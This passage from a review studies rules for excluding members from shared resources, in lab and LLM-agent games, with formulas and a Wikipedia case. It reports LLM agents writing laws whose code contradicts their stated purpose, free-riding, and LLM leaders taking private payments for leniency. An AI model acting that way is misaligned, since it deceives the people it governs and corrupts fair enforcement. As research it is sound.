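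The 28-point figure also combines votes with and without lengthy reasoning. Across votes without lengthy reasoning on removing either a peer or the voter itself, the note reduced approval by 14.6 points, and it barely changed the votes of four of the eight models.

### Run the rule forward and see whom it catches

Several laws from Rehm's games show why a reviewer of such a law should not rely on its description or on a preview of its immediate effects.

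The law that removed four of five members was described as using a "fair lottery," but its code instead ranked members by how long they had been active. All five had been there from the start, so they were presumably tied, in which case the program kept whoever came first in its list.

Another law, written by Qwen 3.5 122B, passed unanimously after a preview showed all five agents as active members. One line of the code recalculated membership every round, and two rounds later four of the agents were no longer active members.

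When fish are scarce, the law that Rehm reused for the voting experiment limits catches and then removes anyone whose last catch plus savings is less than 7. Although it looks like a conservation measure, it would expel an agent that had taken less than the others, whether that agent deliberately caught only 5 to spare the lake or was unable to catch more.

A welfare law written by Mistral Small 4 failed in the same way. It was meant to top up the savings of poor members, but its code didn't take the money from the treasury. The preview showed no error because nobody was poor enough to qualify at the time. Whenever someone qualified later, the software cancelled the payment because the accounts didn't balance.

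A reviewer would find all these problems by running the law for several rounds from many different starting points, including a nearly empty lake, members with unequal savings, and one member who catches less than the rest. For each run, the reviewer should list whom the law removes and check that list against the law's description. Running the law again with the members in a different order would show whether it removes people based on their position in that order.

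It is less clear how much of this to show voters who are members. Naming the people at risk helps them defend themselves, but it could also defeat a law that the group needs in order to survive. An outside reviewer should see everything, because they have no membership to protect.

### When agents can fine one another

Other studies have given language models milder sanctions in versions of the public goods game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give that member 1.

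The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted an agent as a free rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
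| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment this one was based on gave 18.3. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often free-ride. The results for the two o1 models fit that conclusion well, but those for o3-mini are less clear, because its average contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. The o1-preview and high-reasoning o3-mini results each come from a single run. These were also early reasoning models, tested at the beginning of 2025. In Rehm's later experiment, lengthy reasoning helped groups survive fatal scarcity, but it did so by making them more willing to exile members.

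People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. Another possible explanation is that punishment reduces the group's total. A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another, while each punishment destroys 4 tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. Agents trying to raise the group's total would have good reason to prefer rewards, as long as rewards kept contributions high.

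Punishment can also fail to increase contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, discussed in the previous section, compared games with and without punishment using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The option to punish lowered the models' final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens out of 20, whereas it had raised people's from 3.0 to 15.2.

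One reason may be that the models needed punishment less. Without it, people's contributions had collapsed by the last round, while the models were still giving between 8 and 16 tokens. Poor targeting probably also contributed. Agents that received more punishment in one round did not deal out noticeably more in the next, so retaliation was not the reason. Calling the punishment a "fee" or "deduction" made no consistent difference. The amount of punishment is uncertain, though, because the software recorded a zero whenever it could not interpret an agent's answer.

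*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found similar effects in a wider range of models. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where comparison was possible, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions generally fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

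### Giving one agent the power to punish

Putting a single agent in charge could prevent scattered or excessive punishment. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) appointed one of five agents as manager and gave it separate budgets for punishing and rewarding the others. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and counted any contribution above zero as cooperation.

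In their most striking result, Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% when agents were given both a manager that could punish them and the ability to talk to one another. In another experiment without a manager, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%, so the manager's power to punish explains little of the rise.

Mixed groups that could talk in both conditions give a better comparison. With an elected manager, 99% to 100% of decisions were cooperative. Without one, the rate was 99.5% in the mixture without Qwen and between 80.5% and 90% in the five mixtures with it. So a manager may help when a group contains a persistent free rider.

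Even this result is uncertain, because the groups without a manager played only two games per mixture, and apparently identical conditions sometimes gave very different results. In two sets of games without a manager or communication, Gemini cooperated 96% and 55.5% of the time, and DeepSeek 64% and 97%.

Elections rarely removed a manager. Single-model groups kept theirs in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises about contributions when punishers were identified, and between 2% and 4.3% when punishers were anonymous. Qwen broke about 21% in both cases.

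An appointed enforcer can also be corrupt. Baltaji and Varshney, whose game appeared in the first section, let members offer private payments to the leader who set their fines. They ran 4,320 games with groups of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 agents. They told some leaders only to maximise their own payoff, others to increase the group's earnings as well, and others to put the group's earnings first.

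The Luna leaders were lenient towards members who offered to pay. Leaders who pursued only their own payoff fined members who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they made no offer and 1.8 if they made one. For leaders instructed to put the group first, the averages were 2.3 and 0.7. Members chose whether to make an offer, so other differences between them may have affected the fines. If such a leader governed people with unequal means, it would probably give the heaviest fines to those who could afford neither to contribute nor to pay.

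Haiku members rarely offered private payments, and their leaders usually did not reward the few who did. The problem in Haiku groups was excessive punishment. When private payments became possible, leaders who pursued their own payoff raised fines by 26%, and members' contributions fell by 16%. In games without payments or disclosure, Haiku groups earned less under leaders told to put the group first (66 points a round) than under leaders who pursued their own payoff (83 points). With no contributions and no fines, they would have earned 50.

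Baltaji and Varshney then disclosed past contributions, offers and fines to everyone, both in ordinary groups and in groups with a scripted free rider who contributed nothing and offered the leader 1 point every round. The table shows how disclosure changed the group's earnings. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Leader's instructions | Luna, ordinary group | Haiku, ordinary group | Luna, with free rider | Haiku, with free rider |
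|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | −7.3%* | +3.7% | −15.2%* | −4.5%* |
| Also raise group earnings | −1.5% | +0.8% | −12.4%* | −6.1%* |
| Put group earnings first | −2.0% | +9.1%* | −3.5% | −8.6%* |

Disclosure never helped when the free rider was present. It let members see that someone was contributing nothing and, in the Luna groups, that a small payment bought leniency, but it gave them no power to replace the leader. The experiment disclosed everything together, so it can't show which of these facts caused the harm.

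### How far such agents can stand in for people

Testing a rule on language models is much cheaper than testing it on people, but the models may play differently. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare the two in strategic games, and each reports at least one measured difference. The differences vary in direction, with some models fairer or more cooperative than people and others worse at coordinating.

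Research on exclusion depends most on how players behave after several rounds under a rule, which is when the models resemble people least. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, eight of eleven models made contributions close to people's in the first round, but none did by the final round. People usually contribute less as this game goes on, but only one model did, and seven ended up contributing more than they had at the start.

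People also differ from one another in ways that copies of one model do not. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested 360 combinations of model size, prompt wording, randomness and other settings, and none reproduced the spread of human contributions. Increasing the randomness only scattered the agents' choices more widely around one typical choice, while people include distinct types, such as those who give only if others do. Testing a rule on copies of one model may therefore not reveal which kinds of people it would wrongly exclude.

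These agents are still useful for finding faults in a rule that don't depend on human psychology, such as a condition that removes members by their place in a list. They can't show whether people would contribute more when threatened with exclusion, or return from it willing to cooperate. The virtual players in the pool game, which imitated recorded human games, are better suited to that, but they also need to be checked against new people. If a rule will govern language-model agents, the tests should use the same models and prompts as the real system and be repeated whenever either changes.

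## Measuring what exclusion costs the excluded and the group

When a rule excludes someone, that person loses income, and the group may lose what they would have contributed. Most studies report the group's total earnings, which can rise even while a few members lose almost everything, so researchers need to measure the losses from exclusion separately.

### What to record

An auditor can calculate most of these measures from a log of every player's offers and returns:

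- Lost surplus is what a player would have kept without the exclusion, minus what they did keep. In the pool game, a natural comparison is the 14.3 units a round that each of four players can keep from a full pool.
- The length of an exclusion is the number of consecutive rounds in which the player could not take part. If the game ends first, the auditor knows only a minimum.
- The chance of re-entry per round is the number of re-entries divided by the number of rounds that players spent excluded.
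- The share never readmitted is the proportion of excluded players who were still out at the end. An auditor should leave out exclusions that began in the last few rounds, because they had no time to end.
- The re-entry offer is the first offer large enough for the player to contribute again.
- The contributions lost to the group are what the player would have put in, minus what the group saves by giving that player nothing.

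No single measure is enough. Suppose a planner excludes ten players, readmits eight of them after two rounds and never readmits the other two, who sit out the last 20 rounds. The median exclusion lasts two rounds and the mean is 5.6. The ten players sit out 56 rounds in total and eight of them re-enter, so the chance of re-entry is 14% per round. None of these figures shows that a fifth of the excluded players never came back.

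Koster and colleagues also reported the average number of active players over a game. This average is a good summary of how much exclusion there was, but it doesn't show how evenly exclusion was spread across players. An average of three active players out of four could mean that everyone missed a quarter of the rounds, or that one person missed all of them.

A player can lose more from a small re-entry offer than from the exclusion before it. Suppose a player returns to the pool game with an offer of 10 units, and the rule then offers 1.4 units for each unit returned. Even if the player returns every whole unit, the offer takes five rounds to get back to 50, and the player keeps almost nothing in the meantime. This adds about 70 units to the player's loss, nearly as much as another five rounds of exclusion.

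### The expected loss from one exclusion

A short formula combines several of these measures. Let s be the surplus a player would keep in each round, d the chance that the game continues after each round, and q the chance that an excluded player re-enters after each round. The expected loss L, counted from the first excluded round, is s for that round, plus the same loss again if the game continues and the player is still out:

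L = s + d · (1 − q) · L

Solving for L gives

L = s / (1 − d(1 − q))

In the pool game with a full pool, s is 14.3. If d is 0.95, a game lasts 20 rounds on average. A permanent ban has q = 0, and a player with a one-in-three chance of re-entry each round is out for three rounds on average.

| | Permanent ban | Ban averaging three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the first excluded round | 286 | 39 |
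| The same loss, seen from the round before | 271 | 37 |
| Gain from keeping one whole offer | 35.7 | 35.7 |

The second row is the relevant one for deterrence. A player who keeps the whole offer gains 50 − 14.3 = 35.7 units immediately. The ban starts a round later, and only if there is another round, so the loss from it must be multiplied by 0.95. The loss from the short ban is just large enough to deter the player, while the loss from the permanent ban is more than seven times the gain.

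The pool-game planner's exclusions usually lasted one to five rounds, so this threshold falls in the middle of their range. The threshold depends heavily on how long players expect the game to last. When d is 0.8, a ban of random length must average about 6.7 rounds to deter, although five rounds are enough if the length is fixed. Random bans are less efficient because some are so long that the game will often end before the player has finished serving them.

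### When the rule punishes a cooperator by mistake

Now suppose that a rule misreads a cooperator's return as a defection in a fraction e of rounds, perhaps because of a slip or a lost message. For each round that the cooperator plays, the average number of rounds they later miss is

A = d · e / (1 − d(1 − q))

and the share of expected earnings they lose is A / (1 + A). With e at 2%, A is 0.38 for permanent bans and 0.052 for bans averaging three rounds. Out of an expected 20 rounds, the cooperator therefore misses about 5.5 under permanent bans and one under short bans.

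| Rounds misread | Earnings lost, permanent bans | Earnings lost, bans averaging three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 5% |
| 5% | 49% | 11% |

Mistakes also weaken the threat of a ban, because cooperators who sometimes miss rounds anyway earn less, which leaves a defector with less to lose. With 2% of rounds misread, a defector loses only 34.5 units to the short ban, relative to cooperating, which is slightly less than the 35.7 gained by defecting. To deter defection again, the ban must average a little over 3.1 rounds, or about 4.2 if the rule also overlooks one in five real defections. Poor detection therefore creates pressure for longer bans, which also fall on the people the rule misreads.

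For simplicity, these figures assume that the other players keep the pool full throughout, that a returning player immediately gets a full offer of 50, and that the chance of re-entry never changes. The last assumption would be badly wrong in the earlier example with ten exclusions. Eight players would lose about 28 units each, and the two the planner never readmitted could expect to lose 286 each.

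The assumption that errors affect everyone equally is probably the most dangerous. Suppose instead that the rule misreads a tenth of cooperators 20% of the time and never misreads the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%. Under permanent bans, the average loss across all cooperators is now only 8%, but the misread tenth lose 79% of their expected earnings. Even with short bans, they lose 34%. People with unreliable connections or low capacity could be in this position. An auditor should therefore calculate error rates for each person or group, since an acceptable average can hide a few people whom the rule repeatedly excludes.

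### When the group loses too

In the pool game, excluding a sustainable contributor costs the rest of the group nothing, because a full pool refills to 200 either way.

Most laboratory studies of exclusion use a public goods game in which expelling a contributor lowers the earnings of those who remain. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, for example, gave each of six players 10 tokens a round, and every contributed token paid 0.6 to each member, regardless of group size. If all six contribute everything, each earns 36 a round. If the group expels one of them and the rest still contribute everything, the other five earn 30 each. The expelled player keeps an endowment of 10 a round, so the total for all six falls from 216 to 160.

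Expelling a complete free rider, by contrast, immediately costs only the person expelled. While that player is in the group, the five contributors earn 30 tokens each and the free rider earns 40. After the expulsion, the contributors still earn 30 and the free rider earns 10, so the contributors gain only if somebody gives more as a result. If the target had been giving half of their endowment, each remaining member would lose 3 tokens a round. Whether exclusion benefits the group therefore depends on how much the threat of exclusion raises other people's contributions, which only experiments can show.

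### Permanent expulsion in the laboratory

Some of the strongest results come from *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), in which students at Brown University played in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round, and each dollar contributed paid 0.2 to every member. After each round but the last, members could vote to expel others, and half the votes were enough. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid a quarter of an experimental dollar. Expelled players joined a second group, where they received only 5 experimental dollars a round.

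In groups without expulsion, contributions fell from 67% of endowments in the first round to 8% in the last. New groups that could expel members began at 87% and mostly stayed between 90% and 94%. When the same people played again, every remaining member contributed their full endowment in rounds 10 through 13.

In the first round, before anyone had been excluded, the threat of exclusion alone seems to have raised contributions by about 20 percentage points. Votes that fell short of a majority also worked as warnings, since players who received more of them raised their contributions more.

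Groups expelled relatively few of their 16 members, on average 4.5 in groups that had already played without expulsion, 2.25 in new groups and 1.25 when those new groups played again. But the people they expelled lost a lot. The second group, made up of expelled people, never had enough members to make contributing worthwhile, so most of them soon stopped and earned about 5 experimental dollars a round. A member of a fully cooperating group of 15 earned 30. Someone expelled after the first round could therefore lose about 350 experimental dollars over the remaining 14 rounds. This was worth about $12, while participants earned an average of about $25 for the whole session.

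Even so, average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in all twelve games with expulsion than in any of the four without it. The case for expulsion in this experiment is strong if we consider only total earnings.

Most of the people whom groups expelled had contributed something in that same round, and the average was just over 6 dollars out of 10. Groups were removing their lowest contributors, who were not necessarily free riders. In the final round, when members could no longer vote to expel anyone, contributions dropped sharply. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust one another. If they are right, a group that stops enforcing an expulsion rule may have less voluntary cooperation than it could otherwise have built.

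Losing a member damages a group of six much more than a group of 16, which is why *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) used the smaller size. Sixteen groups played ten rounds with expulsion and ten without, and half of them started with expulsion. With expulsion, the remaining members contributed more than 80% of their endowments in most rounds. Counting expelled players as contributing nothing lowers the figure to about 70%, still well above the level without expulsion.

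These small groups used expulsion much more freely. They expelled 33 of the 96 participants, 16 of them in the first two rounds, when members had hardly any evidence about one another. Average earnings rose slightly, but the evidence is weaker than for contributions. The 2005 version reported the gain as significant, although one test was significant only at the 7% level. The abstract of the published article, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), describes the effect on earnings only as positive.

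### Do groups want the power to exclude?

When expulsion is permanent, researchers can't observe how people behave after they return. *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* (Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, 2019) divided the game into four phases of five rounds. Before each phase, groups of five voted on whether to allow exclusion. An excluded player kept the endowment but received no income from the public good until the next phase, when they rejoined the same group.

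In one version, adopting exclusion was free. In the other, adopting it reduced everyone's endowment from 10 tokens to 8, whether or not the group excluded anyone.

| | Without exclusion | With free exclusion | With costly exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 41% | 76% | 74% |
| Earnings of members still in the group | 14.1 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Earnings of all players | 14.1 | 15.7 | 12.4 |

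Free exclusion raised average earnings by about 11%, even counting the people excluded. Costly exclusion lowered average earnings by 12%, although contributions rose by almost the same amount as with free exclusion. Someone who looked only at contributions would have judged both successful.

Support for exclusion grew as players gained experience. When exclusion was free, the share of players voting for it rose from 37% before the first phase to 80% before the last. When it was costly, support rose from 16% to 49%, although players who had costly exclusion earned less on average. Dannenberg and colleagues think that some people value a fairer outcome enough to pay for it. Some voters may also have overestimated how much exclusion would earn them.

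The researchers checked whether the groups that chose exclusion were already more cooperative. They gave matching groups the same sequence of games without a vote. Contributions were much the same, so the power to exclude seems to have mattered more than who chose it.

Of the players who took part in at least one phase with free exclusion, 47% were excluded at some point. Groups excluded only their lowest contributors. These players contributed more when they returned, but still less than the others, and groups were more likely to exclude them again than to exclude players who had never been excluded. This is most likely because their contributions had not risen enough. Reputation can't explain it, because the screen listed contributions in random order, without names.

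The formula covers only one exclusion at a time, so it leaves out the added cost of repeated exclusion. If a third of returning players are soon excluded again after each return, players who are excluded at least once will be excluded 1.5 times on average.

### How people behave when they return

In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2020) tested whether the length of a ban changes what people do afterwards. Groups of four shared an account of 80 units in each of 20 rounds. Each player could withdraw up to 20 units, and each unit left in the account paid 0.4 to every active member. Two votes excluded a player, who then received 10 units a round.

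Some groups could not exclude anyone. In others, each exclusion lasted one round, three rounds, or a length between the two that the members chose by vote. The account shrank by 20 units with each absence.

| Length of exclusion | Share of units left in the account | Earnings of active members | Earnings of all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 15% | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| One round | 49% | 24.8 | 21.6 |
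| Three rounds | 75% | 26.2 | 22.6 |
| Chosen by vote | 64% | 26.2 | 22.5 |

(The first column covers only groups with at least three active members, because with two there is nothing to gain from cooperating.)

Exclusion greatly increased cooperation but left average earnings almost unchanged. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. With three-round bans, active members earned 4.3 units a round more than players in groups without exclusion, while excluded players earned 11.9 less. These earnings imply that players were excluded for 23% of all rounds, and the losses in those rounds cancelled most of the active members' gain.

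With one-round bans, people were excluded for about 22% of rounds. Shorter bans did not reduce the total time people spent excluded, because groups excluded people more often. One-round bans were also a weaker deterrent.

How players behaved after a ban depended on who had chosen its length. In the next table, the withdrawal figures come from the 2017 draft of the study. The last column comes from the later version and shows how many returning players immediately voted to exclude every other active member.

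| Ban | Returning player's withdrawal | Group's average withdrawal | Voted to exclude everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, fixed | 15.1 | 14.7 | 43% |
| Three rounds, fixed | 9.2 | 6.7 | 27% |
| One round, chosen by vote | 8.7 | 9.7 | 8% |
| Three rounds, chosen by vote | 14.5 | 12.7 | 46% |

Returning players' withdrawals stayed close to those of their groups, so the raw averages are a poor measure of the bans' effect. Solda and Villeval therefore adjusted for how much the rest of the group had been taking and how far the player had exceeded the average before the ban. When the ban's length was fixed, players who had missed three rounds withdrew 4.0 units less on their return than those who had missed one, but they withdrew 3.4 units more when the group's members had chosen the length.

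The same contrast appeared in the votes for revenge. A one-round ban provoked much less revenge when the group could have chosen three rounds, presumably because it looked lenient. After adjustment, the length of a fixed ban made no significant difference to revenge. Solda and Villeval conclude that people respond to the intentions they see behind a punishment as well as to its severity.

That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on 37 groups with exclusion, and members did not assign bans at random. Groups gave longer bans to people who had repeatedly taken too much, and such people may also be more inclined to retaliate. The draft also reported that a one-round ban improved later cooperation more when members had chosen it, but that difference was no longer significant in the final version.

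Players generally took less just after returning from a ban than they had before it. Relative to the change among players who had not been banned, the drop was about 5 units after a fixed one-round ban and 6 after a fixed three-round ban. Some of this drop would probably have happened without the ban, because groups excluded people after unusually large withdrawals, which are likely to be followed by smaller ones.

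The main lesson for someone designing a planner is that the same three missed rounds can have different effects depending on how the excluded person understands them. The formula for expected loss does not account for this, and virtual players would not show the effect if they had never experienced a ban whose length someone had chosen. It is unclear whether people would read leniency or malice into a short ban from a neural network, since the voters in these experiments were other people.

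### Harm that earnings do not show

Exclusion hurts people in ways that surplus doesn't measure. Solda and Villeval cite psychological experiments in which exclusion caused anger and lowered self-esteem, and research linking lasting exclusion to depression. Brain-imaging studies found activity in areas involved in responding to pain and coping with it. Even exclusion by a computer lowers people's reported self-esteem, so exclusion by an automated planner may hurt no less than exclusion by peers. Other experiments found that people conformed more and worked harder once a group took them back, so an auditor who saw only the higher contributions could mistake distress for successful rehabilitation.

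Laboratory experiments also limit how much anyone can lose. Participants in all four experiments still received some income while excluded, which Dannenberg and colleagues compare to leaving people their livelihood. The pool game gives an excluded player nothing. If people depended on such a pool for food or rent, losing three rounds' income could do harm that no later offer would repair.

### Newcomers on Wikipedia

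A public good can lose contributors without formally excluding them. Anyone may edit Wikipedia, but other editors can undo a newcomer's work within seconds, and the newcomer may never try again.

*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) examines why the number of active editors on the English Wikipedia had been falling since 2007. It traces the decline mainly to newcomers who left soon after they started. Wikipedia's editors had responded to rapid growth and vandalism with stricter rules and with software that reverted suspect edits or helped people find and revert them. Well-meaning newcomers increasingly had their work rejected, and newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay. This does not prove that rejection drove them away, since weaker contributors may be both more likely to have their work rejected and quicker to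 leave. In 2018, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill found similar patterns in hundreds of other wikis.

Later work complicates the idea that automation is what harms newcomers. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2021), TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker compared edits that scored just above and just below the thresholds at which software flagged them as possibly damaging. Flagged edits were more likely to be reverted, and the increase was larger for established editors than for people whom moderators already tended to distrust. Without a flag, moderators seem to have relied more on who made the edit. Other editors were also less likely to overturn reverts of flagged edits, which suggests that the flags did not simply lead moderators to make more mistakes.

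That study measured how moderators treated edits, not which editors left. A reverted newcomer can edit again immediately, so by the usual definition the exclusion has no duration. But if the newcomer never returns, Wikipedia loses the same future work as it would under a permanent ban. Researchers could measure that loss by following newcomers whose edits fell just above and just below such a threshold and comparing how many were still contributing several months later.

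## Telling people who cannot contribute from people who will not

In most of the laboratory games above, every player could have contributed everything, so a low contribution was a choice. Outside the laboratory, some people contribute little because they are poor, ill or unskilled. A rule based only on contributions treats them as defectors, and giving them less can leave them unable to contribute at all.

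### A player who needs 20 units a round

In the earlier example, a pool-game player must keep 20 units a round to live on and returns everything else. Suppose the other three return 80% of what they receive, and the planner uses the proportional rule.

In the first round, everyone gets 50 units. The player with needs returns 30 and the others return 40 each, for a total of 150. That would grow to 210, but the ceiling limits the pool to 200. The player with needs supplied a fifth of the returns, so their next offer is a fifth of the pool, or 40. The table continues the calculation. Capacity is the most that player could return in that round.

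| Round | Offer | Capacity | Returned | Share of offer returned | Offer to each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 53.3 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 26% | 57.7 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 63.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 66.7 |

The player's effort (contribution divided by capacity) stays at 100% as long as they have any capacity. But the share of each offer that they return falls every round, because the offers shrink and the same 20 units take up more of each one. The player looks like a free rider who is getting worse, although only the offers have changed.

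By round 4, the player is also 10.3 units short of what they need to live on. Koster and colleagues compare the proportional rule to cutting unemployment benefits, which may cause long-term ill health and so make it harder to return to work.

A player with no such needs who chooses to keep 20 units a round produces the same record for the first three rounds. The records could differ from round 4, because only the player without needs can return 9 of the 9.7 units. If that player returned every whole unit from then on, they would get back above 50 in round 14. But if they go on keeping everything, their record will be the same as that of someone who has no choice.

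This kind of exclusion is more likely when the other players return a large share of what they receive. While the pool is full, the proportional rule reduces the offer of anyone who returns a smaller share than the others. For example, a player who starts with 50 units and keeps the 12 they need returns 76%, which is more than the 71.4% that sustains the pool. If the others return 80%, this player's offers still shrink, slowly at first, and reach zero after about ten rounds. The interpolating rule would keep offering this player 50 units for as long as the pool stayed full.

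### Games in which some players cannot contribute

Players in the pool game can only return whole units, so a player offered less than 1 cannot contribute. That player appears in the data as a 0, the same as a player who was offered 50 and kept it all. Slightly larger offers can also mislead. A player offered 1.9 can return at most 1, or 53%, which looks like a half-hearted contribution. Researchers could avoid this confusion by recording the most each player could return alongside what they did return.

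In the network game of Oin and colleagues, inability to contribute is a central part of the design. It has 50 agents with an average of four neighbours each. Every agent is the centre of one pool and a member of each neighbour's pool, so an agent with d neighbours belongs to d + 1 pools. An agent that cooperates contributes

d + 1 + 0.5 · (stock − (d + 1))

and divides this equally among its pools. An agent with a stock below d + 1 cannot cooperate. Each pool grows by 50%, up to a limit that depends on how many of its members cooperate, and is then shared out among the members. Every agent also consumes d units a round, plus 5% of any stock above d. Agents choose by imitation: each compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and is more likely to copy the neighbour if the neighbour did better.

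All agents start with 20 units, and a random half cooperate at first. Under the proportional rule, a defector receives nothing. If it has four neighbours and keeps defecting, consumption reduces its stock to 15.2, 10.6, 6.3 and then 2.2 over four rounds. It then has less than the minimum of 5 units needed to cooperate, so an unlucky first choice can exclude it permanently. This is why the rule kept cooperation at only about half and produced high inequality.

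Equal sharing failed because defectors did better than cooperators, so agents copied the defectors until almost nobody contributed. The Gini coefficient ended near 0 in three kinds of network and near 1 in the fourth, where only a very few agents still had anything.

The trained planner could see each agent's stock, contribution and number of neighbours. Oin and colleagues rewarded it only for the average stock, but the planner also raised cooperation to nearly 100% and kept the Gini coefficient at about 0.3. These results are from 200 rounds on scale-free networks, in which a few agents have many neighbours and most have few.

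The planner had help discovering its rule. Without help, it ended training with 5% cooperation. When it began by imitating the equal and proportional rules, it reached 61%. When it could also imitate a version of the interpolating rule, it averaged 94% and exceeded 90% in seven of eight training runs. The researchers removed the imitation halfway through training.

The simpler rule derived from this planner protects poorly connected agents. When a pool is centred on an agent with two neighbours, the rule reserves part of the pool for that agent, whatever the agent contributed. The reserved part is 14% when the members' average stock is below 67 units and 47% when it is between 67 and 253. In the poorest of these pools, the rule divides another 10% equally.

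Suppose such an agent has 3.3 units left, just above its minimum of 3, and contributes nothing. Its two neighbours both cooperate, and each has 40 units and four neighbours. The pool grows to 13.5 units, and the agent gets about 2.4 of them. It consumes about 2.1, so it can still cooperate later. Under the proportional rule, it would get nothing and fall below the minimum in the next round.

The rule is almost proportional in pools centred on agents with three to six neighbours, although it shares about 6% equally when the members are poor. In pools centred on the best-connected agents, it shares up to 32% equally when stocks are high, so those agents accumulate less.

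On scale-free networks, this rule produced a Gini coefficient of 0.28, the same as Oin and colleagues found when they made every agent cooperate and shared every pool equally. Some inequality remains even then because agents with more neighbours belong to more pools. The results held when the researchers changed the growth rate, the pools' limits, the number of agents and the randomness of imitation.

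The simpler rule copies the planner least accurately in the pools of agents with two neighbours, where its error reaches about a sixth of an average share. The planner may therefore treat these agents somewhat differently. A more important limitation is that the planner had accurate information about every agent's stock, which the agents could not hide. The study shows that a rule with such information can protect agents that cannot contribute.

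### Four standards for a fair contribution

Even with perfect information, a designer has to decide how much each person should give. Suppose the planner offers 50 units to each player from a full pool, and one player needs 20. The group must return 142.9 units in total to refill the pool. Four standards divide that total differently:

| Standard | Player with needs returns | Player with needs keeps | Each other player returns | Each other player keeps |
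|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 35.7 | 14.3 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Equal shares of endowment | 35.7 | 14.3 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Equal effort | 23.8 | 26.2 | 39.7 | 10.3 |
| Equal sacrifice | 20.7 | 29.3 | 40.7 | 9.3 |

Equal amounts are the easiest to understand and check. The planner needs no information about anyone's circumstances, and nobody gains by appearing poor. This standard works well when members have similar means, but here it would leave the player with needs short by 5.7 units.

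If everyone must contribute the same share of their endowment, people who have more contribute more. Wealth is often easier to observe than need, and Democratic AI's planner judged contributions roughly as shares of endowment. But in the pool game everyone gets the same offer, so requiring equal shares is the same as requiring equal amounts. This standard helps people who receive little, but not people who receive as much as everyone else and have higher costs.

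Under equal effort, everyone returns the same share of their capacity, which is 79.4% in this example. Someone who gives all they can counts as a full cooperator, however little they give. The planner must know what each person needs and can do.

Equal sacrifice means that contributing should reduce everyone's well-being equally. The table applies this to the last unit each person returns. If everyone values income beyond their needs in the same way, they should all have the same amount left after meeting those needs, which is 9.3 units here. Under equal effort, the player with needs would have 6.2 units left and the others 10.3. The objection to equal sacrifice is that nobody can measure well-being precisely enough to compare it between people.

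In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hubner, Staab and colleagues distinguish a person's endowment, which limits how much they can contribute, from their productivity, which determines how much good each contribution does. If a rule measures only results, an unskilled person who works hard can look the same as a skilled one who hardly tries.

### What people expect of one another

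Experiments suggest that people often take capacity into account when they can see it. Reuben and Riedl, in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, had groups of three play ten rounds of a public goods game. Players normally received 20 points a round, and each contributed point usually paid 0.5 to every member. In some groups one member had an advantage. Without punishment, contributions declined in every kind of group. When players could pay 1 point to take 3 from another, average contributions were as follows:

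| Advantage of one member | Advantaged member gave | Each other member gave |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.2 |
| 40 points, but may contribute only 20 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| 40 points, and may contribute them all | 28.3 | 15.4 |
| Gets 0.75 per contributed point | 14.6 | 12.2 |

Reuben and Riedl then used punishment to estimate which contribution standard players were enforcing in groups that did not contribute fully. Where the richer member could contribute everything, the poorer members expected about 2.2 times as much from that member as from themselves. The richer member expected the others to give a little over half as much. Where the richer member could contribute only 20 points, both sides enforced roughly equal contributions, although the richer member had twice as much as each of the others.

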